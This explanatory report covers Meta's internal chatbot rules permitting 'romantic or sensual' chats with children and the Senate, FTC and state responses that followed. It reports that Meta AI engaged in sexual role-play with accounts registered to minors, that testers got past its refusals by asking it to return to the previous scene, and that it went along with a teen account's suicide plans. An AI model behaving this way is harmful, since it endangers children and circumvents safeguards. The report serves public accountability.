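# Senate, FTC and state scrutiny of Meta's AI chatbots and minors in 2025

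## Meta's chatbots and the internal rules Reuters published

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, runs AI chatbots inside its apps. On 14 August 2025, the news agency Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). The rules allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A Senate subcommittee, other senators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the main US consumer protection agency) and state attorneys general then demanded records, explanations or changes, and Meta announced new limits for teenage users.

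What Meta's rules permitted, what its chatbots said to minors, and how often they said it are separate questions that need separate evidence. The evidence is much better for the rules than for the frequency. In this report, a minor is anyone under 18, a teen is 13 to 17, and a child is under 13. The FTC later used the words this way, but Meta and the press often use "child" more loosely.

### Meta AI, AI characters and their teenage users

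Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant. It sits in the search bar of Meta's apps, and people use it to look things up, collect ideas or chat. AI characters are chatbots with a name and a personality. Meta made some of them, and users made many more with AI Studio, Meta's tool for building and publishing characters. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), the user-made characters run on the same technology as Meta AI. Meta AI could also role-play and speak in voices that Meta had licensed from celebrities, so either product can serve as a companion chatbot, meaning one that acts as a friend, partner or confidant.

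A May 2025 letter on the website of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) said that nearly a billion people used Meta AI each month. That figure covers all ages and does not show how many minors used it for companionship.

Anyone aged 13 or over could use Meta AI in mid-2025, but reports differ on whether teens could use its AI characters. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters after a long campaign by staff in late 2024. In *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, the technology news site 404 Media reported that when it tried AI Studio at the end of April 2025, several accounts with under-18 birthdates got an error page, while adult accounts got in as usual. Yet *Meta AI*, an undated risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates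 media for families, describes teens chatting with both Meta-made and user-made characters. Its testers received "selfies" on teen accounts from a Meta-made character called "Older bro Zach".

Both accounts may be right. 404 Media tested the page for creating and finding characters, and blocking that page may not have blocked access to the characters Meta itself publishes. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Meta didn't announce that it would completely remove teen access to AI companions until January 2026, which implies that some access had lasted until then. A minor who had signed up with an adult's birthdate presumably had the same access as an adult.

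Senators later cited usage figures from a survey about companion chatbots in general, not just Meta's. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media between 30 April and 14 May 2025. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that, of the teens surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Thirteen percent of all teens surveyed used one daily, and 8% chose "romantic or flirtatious interactions" as a description of their use.

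These figures do not measure use of Meta's chatbots. The definition that respondents read gave the companion services Character.AI and Replika as examples and counted ChatGPT and Claude when someone used them as companions, but it did not mention Meta. Robb and Mann add that some teens may have counted ordinary uses such as homework help, which would inflate the numbers, and they give a margin of sampling error of 4.2 percentage points. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the survey, also backed legislation to ban companion chatbots for minors in its announcement of the results, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Still, the method is public and the sample reasonable, and the survey supports the modest claim that companion chatbots were common among American teens by the spring of 2025.

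### What journalists had found before August 2025

At least one other outlet reported sexual talk between Meta's chatbots and minors before Reuters did. Fast Company, a business magazine, had reported that some of the sexually suggestive chatbots on Meta's apps resembled children. The student publication Scribe Wilcox dates that report to February 2025.

The Wall Street Journal published a larger investigation in April. After learning that Meta staff had concerns, its reporters spent several months holding hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters, posing as users of different ages. When the tests began in January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even if the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It also did this when using celebrity voices, although Meta had assured the celebrities that it would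 keep their voices out of such conversations. In the voice of John Cena, a wrestler and actor, it moved into a graphic sexual scene with a user who had identified as a 14-year-old girl. Meta AI often refused at first or steered the user towards something harmless, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

Meta called the testing manipulative and said the use it depicted was so manufactured that it was "hypothetical". Even so, it blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI, and a separate version for teen accounts would not go beyond kissing.

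Meta's objection was fair on frequency, because deliberate attempts to break a safeguard reveal very little about how many ordinary users would get past it. But the safeguard still failed on accounts that Meta's records listed as belonging to 13-year-olds. A Meta employee had described the same failure in an internal note and wrote that the AI would violate its rules "within a few prompts" even for a user who claimed to be 13. After Meta's fixes, testers at Common Sense Media found that sexual content was filtered much better on teen accounts, though some explicit role-play still got through.

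People who had worked on the chatbots told The Wall Street Journal that this behaviour followed from decisions inside the company. At a hacker conference in 2023, contestants had found Meta's chatbot much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for playing it too safe. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned at the time that this would give minors access to chatbots that would engage in sexual fantasy with them. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. These accounts came mostly from unnamed insiders, and the public did not know the wording of Meta's rules until Reuters obtained a copy.

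### The Content Risk Standards

The document that Reuters reviewed, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", runs to more than 200 pages. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' Canadian version of the Reuters story, says the document defines which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the company's generative AI products. It applied to Meta AI and to the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

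The passage that drew most of the anger made it acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A related rule allowed chatbots to describe a child in terms that show the child's attractiveness. One sample line praised a young person's body as a work of art, and another spoke adoringly to a shirtless eight-year-old. But the rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms indicating that the child was sexually desirable, and the sample of a forbidden line referred to the shape of the body and to touching it.

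The eight-year-old in the sample shows that the permission extended to children far below 13, the minimum age for using Meta AI. The limit applies to children under 13, so the passages Reuters quoted leave it unclear how far a chatbot could go in describing a 14-year-old.

Despite a general ban on hate speech, the rules also let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could write false articles about real people if it labelled the articles untrue. It could also generate images of someone punching or kicking an adult, even an elderly one, as long as they didn't show death or gore. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform that lets users post troubling material is in a different position from one that produces it.

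The document set the limits of what Meta would tolerate from its chatbots. Under these rules, a contractor reviewing a chatbot's answers did not have to reject a reply to a child just because it was romantic. Acceptable outputs, according to the document, were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document is therefore strong evidence of what Meta allowed and which departments approved it, but not of how the chatbots typically behaved. It contains no log of real conversations, so it does not show that Meta's chatbots commonly flirted with children or that any child received a reply like the samples.

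The tests from the spring fill part of that gap, and they also show that the chatbots could go further than the written rules allowed. Graphic sexual role-play with a 13-year-old's account goes well beyond anything Reuters quoted from the rulebook as acceptable.

In Meta's first reply, reported by Global News, spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them. The company did so only after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month. Stone said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations with children, and that its policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to provide the revised text.

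It is hard to know whether the passage was a mistake, as the word "erroneous" implies. The people who approved the 200 pages may not have read every example, so a mistake is possible. But Meta had restricted sexual role-play on teen accounts by April, and the romantic passage was still in the rulebook in August. Either nobody had compared the rules with the product after a public embarrassment, or somebody had and left the passage in. Outsiders did not have the new text, so they could not check what had replaced the old one. Senator Josh Hawley soon began investigating the company's records.

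Reuters also reported that day on a retired man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. He was an adult, so his death is relevant to the dangers of companion chatbots in general but not to the rules for minors.

### The internal messages in the New Mexico case

Evidence about what Meta's managers knew came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed in 2023. The suit originally concerned social media feeds and predators. In November 2025 the state won the right to include chatbot records, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025), over Meta's objection that it could not produce them in time for trial. A filing that drew on internal emails and messages became public on 26 January 2026. The suit led to a court order on chatbots and minors in August 2026, KSL NewsRadio reported.

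The messages Reuters quoted date mostly from the first months of 2024, when Meta was releasing its companion chatbots. Some of the warnings concern adults who role-play with fictional minors. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that creating and marketing under-18 romantic characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block adults from making them, because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, who ran global policy at Meta until early 2025, was worried about real teenagers. In an email, he raised the possibility that teens would use the companions mainly for sexual interactions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

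Zuckerberg's views appear only second-hand, since the documents cited in the filing include no message or memo that he wrote. In February 2024 an employee relayed his belief that Meta should keep its companions from "explicit" sexual talk with at least younger teens, and should stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, however, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", should frame the issue around choice and non-censorship, and should let adults have racier conversations about sex.

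According to messages between two employees in March 2024, Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". The employees also mentioned work on romance chatbots that Meta would allow for users under 18.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" to give an inaccurate picture. He told Reuters that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. That is a fair reading of the employee's February message, but the message commits Zuckerberg to blocking explicit talk only for "at least younger teens" and does not settle whether older teens would be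 blocked too. Stone's quoted reply does not address parental controls.

The March messages also make the explanation Meta gave in August 2025 harder to accept. If staff were building romance chatbots for under-18s in early 2024, romantic conversation with minors was part of the company's product plans, and a rule permitting it looks less like a drafting error. But none of the messages Reuters quoted mentions the Content Risk Standards, so they do not show how the romantic passage got into the rulebook. The extracts also come from one side in a lawsuit, and a fuller set might show that Meta dropped or narrowed the plan.

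## The Senate investigation and the senators' letters

### Hawley's demand for Meta's records

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of Meta on 15 August 2025, the day after Reuters published the rules. He chairs the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) set the subcommittee two questions. One was whether the company's generative AI made it possible to exploit or deceive children, or to harm them in other criminal ways. The other was whether the company had given regulators or the public a false picture of its safeguards. He demanded five groups of records by 19 September:

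- every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the Content Risk Standards, including regional variants and the policies that came before and after them
- a list of the products the standards governed, with the enforcement manuals, known gaps and age controls, including what Meta does when it doesn't know a user's age
- safety reviews, incident logs and similar records that mention minors, sexual or romantic role-play, meetings in person, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, plus anything that staff had prepared for senior leaders on these risks
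- drafts, talking points and statements about minors' safety and medical advice that Meta had written for users, advertisers, app stores, the FTC, Congress or other authorities
- documents showing who decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products

The marked-up copies could show whether the romantic passage was a mistake, as Meta said, because they should show when it was added and who allowed it. The incident logs would come closer to showing what the chatbots had said to real minors. But Hawley did not ask in August how many minors used the chatbots, and without that number even complete logs would be little help in estimating how common the problem was.

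Hawley also told Meta to preserve all relevant material at once, including text messages and personal devices that employees used for company business.

Hawley's letter was a request, despite its commanding tone, and did not mention a subpoena. A company can legally ignore a senator's letter, although knowingly giving false answers to a congressional investigation can be a crime. To force Meta to hand over documents, the Senate would need to issue a subpoena, which it can enforce through contempt proceedings or a lawsuit.

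### The Schatz–Britt and Markey letters

Four days later, ten senators sent Zuckerberg their own letter (U.S. Senate, 2025). Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, led the group of eight Democrats and two Republicans. Hawley was the other Republican.

The senators sent Zuckerberg eleven questions, with answers due on 1 September. In four of them, they asked Meta to promise that its chatbots would not attempt romantic relationships with children, that it would make it clearer to children that the characters are not real people, that it would not target advertising at users under 18, and that it would spend more on research into how chatbots affect children's development. They also asked who had approved the rules for users under 18, how safety work related to the time it took to bring a chatbot to market, and how long Meta thought a minor should spend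 with a chatbot. They requested the updated policies because they could not tell what Meta's revisions covered.

Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* reports that a Meta spokesperson largely repeated what the company had told Reuters about its ban on sexualised content. That response did not address the senators' question about romance, which need not be sexual.

Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, went further on 8 September and asked Meta to stop all minors from using its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots would not put children's privacy and safety at risk (Markey, 2025). He had made the same request in September 2023, when he warned that Meta was rushing the product out.

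Markey wrote that Meta had disregarded the 2023 request. Meta had replied to his letter but kept the chatbots open to teens and, according to Markey, ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on younger users. He concluded that Meta was either hiding such research or not doing it. Internal messages that later emerged in New Mexico show staff worrying about how teens would use the companions, but they don't show whether Meta had studied the effects.

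In Meta's 2023 reply, Kevin Martin, then its vice president for North American policy, wrote that it was "imperative" to build models on data from teens as well as adults. Markey contrasted this with Zuckerberg's suggestion in 2025 that people without a therapist would have an AI. A teenager who confided in a chatbot as if it were a therapist might be supplying training data, and Markey asked Meta to promise not to train its models on young users' data.

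His other questions, with answers due on 29 September, were more technical than those in the Schatz–Britt letter. He requested a copy of the Content Risk Standards and asked how examples got into them. He asked whether Meta's red teams, the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, worked from the document, and whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if a user said they were under 13.

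### The hearing of 16 September

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing a month after he opened the investigation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five witnesses, all of whom testified under oath. Three were parents, and none of their cases involved Meta.

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion service. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 after months of talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. A mother who testified as Jane Doe said that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her son to harm himself. He was alive and in a residential treatment centre. A later statement from Hawley's office about "several parents who lost their children to suicide" was imprecise, since two of the three children had died.

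The other two witnesses were Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, who spoke about adolescent development, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who gave most of the evidence about Meta. Torney said that Meta AI was automatically available to every teen on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and that parents could not turn it off. He described Meta AI's failures in his organisation's tests, including replies that joined in with a test account's plans for suicide. He said that when Common Sense Media shared its findings, only Meta's crisis communications team got in touch, not its safety staff. Asked which companies were worst, he named Meta and Character.AI.

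Torney's complaint about access mattered because Meta had put its assistant inside apps that teenagers already used, whereas a teenager has to seek out Character.AI. Even a low rate of harmful replies in Meta's apps could affect many people, but Torney did not estimate the rate among ordinary users.

The parents' evidence was harder to connect to Meta. Hawley read out the "romantic or sensual" passage and asked Garcia and Doe whether this had happened to their sons. "I realize this a different company, but it's the same policy," he said, and Garcia agreed. Her experience with Character.AI showed how badly such conversations could go, but it did not establish that Character.AI had a rule like Meta's or that Meta's chatbots had done the same to anyone.

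Nobody from Meta came to the hearing, though Hawley said he had asked Zuckerberg directly to appear or send a representative. Hawley's office said in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that Zuckerberg had "turned down the opportunity to testify". Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained that she and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had written to Meta in April about The Wall Street Journal's findings and had got nothing useful back. She read out her office telephone number for Meta's leaders and said that if they did not call, "maybe we'll subpoena you".

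### The September demands and Meta's response

Two days after the hearing, Hawley widened the investigation to five companies: Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, which owns Snapchat. In his new letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) set a deadline of 17 October and attached an annex with thirteen questions and a demand for all related documents.

In the annex, Hawley filled the largest gap in the August letter by asking for the number of Meta's users under 18 and their average hours on the platform over the previous year, with the hours between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. counted separately. He requested every instance in which the chatbots had encouraged, or failed to block, content about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or sexual interactions with children or teens. He also asked how often Meta had seen someone register with a birth date that made them under 13 and then change it within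 an hour to one that made them over 13, which would give a rough idea of how many children got past the age limit this way.

Hawley also asked which features Meta had designed to keep users engaged, how it had weighed them against risks to children, and whether anyone had suppressed or delayed internal research.

Good answers would have been valuable because the senators had poor numbers. Hawley wrote that more than 70% of American children were "now using AI chatbots." The figure evidently came from the Common Sense Media survey, which counted teens who had used an AI companion even once. Markey treated the survey's 52% figure for regular use as a share of those users, but it was a share of all the teens surveyed.

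Even so, parts of the annex did not suit Meta well. Hawley asked for user numbers by "plan type", which makes sense for a chatbot sold by subscription but less sense for an assistant built into free apps. His question about hours referred to "your platform", so Meta could have answered with time spent on Instagram as a whole rather than with its chatbots.

Meta missed the first deadline, 19 September. It blamed a problem with transmitting the files and then delivered a first batch of documents. It is unclear how much of Hawley's August list the batch covered, or whether Meta ever answered the questions in the annex. The usage figures, which would be the most useful part of any answer, do not appear in the later Senate documents on the subject.

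In March 2026, three senior Republican senators complained about Meta's cooperation more generally, writing that the company had failed to fully answer five letters from 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Charles Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote the complaint with Blackburn and Hawley, who chair two of its subcommittees. The five letters did not include either of Hawley's chatbot demands. They concerned the treatment of a whistleblower, advertising aimed at teenagers' emotional states, the safety of teens in Meta's virtual reality platform Horizon Worlds, Meta's dealings with China and the security of WhatsApp data, and claims that Meta had misrepresented risks to young people.

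This omission probably means very little, because the March letter followed up separate inquiries, most of them based on whistleblowers' claims and the first of them Grassley's. It could also mean that Meta had satisfied Hawley on chatbots, but that is less likely. The March letter is better evidence of how weak letters are. Eleven months after Grassley's first request, the senators were still setting Meta new deadlines, even though whistleblowers had given them the titles of documents they wanted. They did not mention a subpoena. It is unclear whether Hawley's subcommittee ever issued one for the chatbot records, but nothing in the letters suggests that it had.

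### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's words

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who signed the Schatz–Britt letter, raised the separate issue of whether people harmed by Meta's chatbots could sue. Section 230, a 1996 law that Wyden helped write, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Wyden argued that it does not protect companies from responsibility for what their chatbots produce.

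His argument depends on who creates the content. Under Section 230, a court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that another party provided. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. A user who posts an abusive message on Facebook is therefore its provider. But when Meta AI sends a teenager a romantic message, the words come from a system that Meta built, trained and runs, not from another person.

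A company could argue against Wyden that its chatbot merely processes other people's information, because its answers depend on what the user types and draw on patterns in text that other people wrote. AI characters complicate the question further, because a user may have written the personality that Meta's model uses. Wyden's argument fits the wording of the law better, since responsibility "in part" is enough. But Evelyn Douek, the Stanford scholar, said the law had not yet settled the question.

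Meta would still have other defences without Section 230. Garcia told the hearing that the companies in her case had claimed First Amendment protection, and that the court had so far rejected the argument. Blumenthal said that companies also call chatbots services rather than products to escape the law on defective products. He compared chatbots to cars sold with faulty brakes. Hawley and Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted victims to have a clearer right to sue. Durbin was preparing a bill, the AI LEAD Act, to create one for harm caused by AI systems.

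### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, short for Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue, got further than any other bill. Hawley introduced it on 28 October 2025 with nineteen co-sponsors from both parties. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version on 30 April 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The vote was 22–0, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*.

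The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban anyone under 18 from using an "AI companion", defined as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets at least one of two further conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Many of Meta's AI characters would probably qualify. Meta AI is harder to classify because the same assistant can answer a homework question and then role-play as a boyfriend.

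Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until they verified that the user was an adult. A birth date typed in by the user would not be enough, but companies could rely on a verified identity document, age information from a bank, device or app store, or another commercially reasonable method. All chatbots, not only companions, would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and none could claim to be a licensed professional.

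The bill would also create two crimes. One is knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes it to them erotically. The other concerns chatbots that induce minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The maximum fine for each offence, and for each breach of the civil rules, would be $250,000, up from $100,000 in the original bill.

The sexual offence would cover role-play like that which The Wall Street Journal got from Meta AI. It would probably not cover the conversations Meta's rulebook allowed, because a chatbot can be "romantic or sensual" without describing sexually explicit conduct. The ban on companions would have to cover those conversations. The bill also does not give families the right to sue, which Hawley and Durbin had called for at the hearing. The federal attorney general could seek penalties and court orders,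 and state attorneys general could seek court orders.

Much of the opposition concerns privacy. Roll Call reported that Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" that would force companies to build stores of sensitive data that would attract criminals. The bill limits what companies may collect and forbids them to share or sell the data, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that defends privacy and free speech online, objected that the original version gave parents no way to consent and users no way to appeal if a company got their age wrong.

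The committee narrowed the bill to require accounts and age checks only for companion chatbots, rather than for nearly every chatbot. EFF accepted that this met some of its broadest concerns, but still opposed age checks tied to people's real identities and the loss of parental choice. The amended text still has no parental consent exception or appeal process. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reported that Hawley defended the bill at the committee meeting as "common sense" and "targeted". That reasonably describes the rules on who must check ages, but it fits the ban less well, because the ban treats a 17-year-old whose parents consent the same as an eight-year-old.

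On 11 May 2026 the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, the list of measures ready for debate by the full chamber. Committee members had already acknowledged that final passage would be difficult, according to MLex (2026). Hawley pressed the Senate majority leader, John Thune, for an immediate vote and threatened to force one.

By August, the Senate Commerce Committee had advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some dealing with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". In a letter to the committee that month, EFF (2026) discussed bills including Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and a measure from Ted Cruz, Republican of Texas.

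The full Senate appears not to have voted on the GUARD Act by early December 2026. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

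## The FTC order and the actions of state attorneys general

### A compulsory study

On 10 September 2025, two days after Markey's letter, the FTC's commissioners resolved to use their compulsory powers to study AI companions. The next day, the FTC announced that it had voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies: Google's parent Alphabet, Character.AI's owner Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI.

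The FTC probably sent Instagram a separate order, even though Meta owns it outright, because the *Order to File a Special Report* tells each company not to collect information from separately incorporated subsidiaries unless it already holds that information. An order to Meta alone might not have covered some of Instagram's own records.

The FTC issued its order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. A company that receives a 6(b) order has 45 days to file a written report, sworn to by the official who prepared or supervised it. If the company can't answer a question fully, it must provide the information it has and explain the gap. Most of the questions cover the period since 1 January 2022. The FTC can go to court against a company that ignores an order, whereas Hawley's letters had no such force.

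The FTC uses 6(b) orders for broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. It did not accuse Meta of breaking any law, and the study cannot by itself lead to a fine or force Meta to change a chatbot.

Melissa Holyoak, one of the three commissioners, had also called for research on chatbots and young users before the Reuters story, in speeches in April and June 2025. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she based this call on reports of alarming conversations with young users and reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing the chatbots with too little protection. She cited two articles, including The Wall Street Journal's investigation of Meta. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* also relies on "media reports", so the agency began with much the same evidence as the public.

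### What the FTC asked about Meta's chatbots

The order covers any "AI companion product or service", which the FTC defines to include any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. This definition is much wider than the name suggests, and a general assistant such as Meta AI meets it even when it is only helping with homework. The order also covers AI characters, whether Meta or a user made them.

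Item 10 of the FTC order is the most important demand for Meta. The FTC asked how each company decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, including with minors, how it trained its chatbots to handle them, and how those decisions affected the output minors received. It also asked for statistics on how common sexually themed output was in each age group. No other official request described here comes as close to covering how often Meta's chatbots produced such output for minors.

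Item 10 has two possible weaknesses. The FTC did not define "sexually themed", so Meta could argue that the term excludes a romantic conversation with no sexual content. And if Meta never measured how common such output was, it may have few statistics to give, although it would then have to explain the gap under oath. Meta would have more trouble withholding the rulebook, because item 15 demands all rules and standards on what the chatbots produce, regardless of date.

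Items 7 and 8 concern money and use. The FTC wanted each product's monthly revenue by age group and an explanation of how the company makes money from the chatbots and tries to lengthen conversations. It also wanted each year's 100 most popular characters in each age group, the number of daily and monthly users, and the time they spend, including the figure for users at the 95th percentile. That last figure would be useful because an average can hide a small group of teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours.

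These questions avoid a fault in Hawley's annex because Meta could not answer them with figures for time spent on Instagram as a whole. But the FTC's definition is so broad that Meta AI's totals will mix companionship with searches and homework. The age groups also depend on what Meta knows about its users, so a 12-year-old who registered as an adult may be counted as one.

In items 11 to 14, the FTC asked how companies tested their chatbots before and after release. Companies had to list every safety measure they had considered, say whether they adopted it, and explain any rejections. They also had to give the job titles of the people who approved each release. If Meta's leaders rejected parental controls in 2024, as messages in the New Mexico case indicate, Meta should have to disclose and explain that decision in its answers.

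In item 16, the FTC asked which methods companies used or considered for working out a user's age, why they rejected any, and what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a minor. In item 17, it asked for monthly numbers of complaints, including those about harm to minors, and for the complaints themselves with identifying details removed. In the same item, it demanded all documents on concerns that employees or contractors raised about the chatbots' harmful effects. That demand would cover warnings like those The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed insiders, and the FTC would be able to read them in full.

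### What COPPA adds

The FTC also asked what companies do to comply with its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Under this 1998 law, a company may not knowingly collect personal information from a child under 13 without notifying the parents and getting their consent. The FTC counts what users type to a chatbot as personal information for the purposes of its order, so COPPA might apply to a child's conversation with Meta AI.

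A COPPA case would depend largely on what Meta knew about children who had given a false birth date. Meta's answers about what users reveal in conversation (item 16) and the number of complaints suggesting that a user is under 13 (item 17) could show whether it had reason to know these children's real ages. COPPA would still be poorly suited to challenging the rulebook's romantic passage, because it regulates data collection and does not protect anyone aged 13 or over.

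### How much the public will learn, and when

The answers go to the FTC, not the public. The agency will publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and it must give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked "confidential". Since Meta and Instagram are one business, the study covers only six corporate groups. A future report could therefore show how common sexual output to minors was across all six without giving a figure for Meta.

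In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving, and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year" (2027). He said that such studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had kept the list of companies short so that the report would not be outdated when it came out. Data was still arriving long after the 45-day deadline, possibly because the order lets companies negotiate narrower demands with FTC staff. Ferguson did not say which companies had answered or how fully.

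Ferguson also wanted to study the market before suing anyone in it, saying, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." Mark Meador, the third commissioner, had instead stressed when the study began that the FTC should act if investigations found violations. The two positions are compatible, but Ferguson's puts little immediate pressure on Meta. If the FTC waits for its own report, a case based on the study is unlikely before 2027, more than a year after Reuters published the rules.

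The FTC has since opened another inquiry into AI companies, which ABC News reported on 30 September 2026 in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*. An agency spokesperson confirmed the investigation without giving details, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. Neither article names Meta or connects the inquiry to the chatbot study. The FTC appears to have published no findings from that study by early December 2026.

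### The attorneys general's letters

State attorneys general had started asking Meta about its chatbots before Reuters obtained the rulebook. On 27 May 2025, a month after The Wall Street Journal's story, 28 of them wrote to Meta's chief legal officer. Their letter, posted on the South Carolina Attorney General's website, requested answers to six questions by 10 June. The attorneys general asked whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether users under 18 could still access it, and whether adults could engage in it with characters meant to be under 18. They also asked whether Meta intended to stop each of these practices.

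The attorneys general asked good questions, because they asked about romance as well as sex. Meta's rulebook still allowed romantic conversations with children that summer, so a full and candid answer in June would probably have revealed the policy two months before Reuters did. It is unclear whether Meta replied. The letter added no new evidence about the chatbots, since its account of their behaviour came from The Wall Street Journal.

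The second letter had more signatories than the first and contained fewer questions. On 25 August, the Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025) sent it to Meta and a dozen other companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The title of the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) is slightly wrong, because two of the 44 jurisdictions, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, are territories. The signatories set no deadline and requested no documents. They told the companies to protect children and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

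The state attorneys general's most serious claim was that AI assistants were engaging in conduct that "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws", though they did not name a law. They argued that conduct that would be criminal if a person did it is not excusable just because a machine does it. But prosecutors cannot charge a chatbot, and to convict a company they would normally have to prove what the people running it knew or intended. Meta's rulebook might help them, since it shows that staff had approved romantic conversations. It would help less with a charge based on sexual conversation, because Meta's written policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors.

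The letter also too readily treats what Meta's rules allowed as evidence of what its chatbots did. It describes those rules as approving "sexualized conversations with minors", which is stronger than the "romantic or sensual" wording Reuters quoted.

Like the senators' letters, neither of these required Meta to do anything. An attorney general can demand records through a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, but has to win a lawsuit or negotiate a settlement to make Meta change its product or pay a penalty.

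Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI on 18 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. Paxton had signed the May letter but not the August one. The investigation concerned possible breaches of privacy law and chatbots that might mislead children by posing as mental health services, so it had little to do with the romantic passage.

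The mental health claim may be easier to fit into existing law than the criminal claim. States have long punished businesses that mislead consumers about what they are buying, and a chatbot that passes for a therapist is a fairly ordinary example. Meta could raise Section 230 in its defence for characters that users wrote. It is unclear what records Texas obtained from Meta.

### New Mexico's lawsuit

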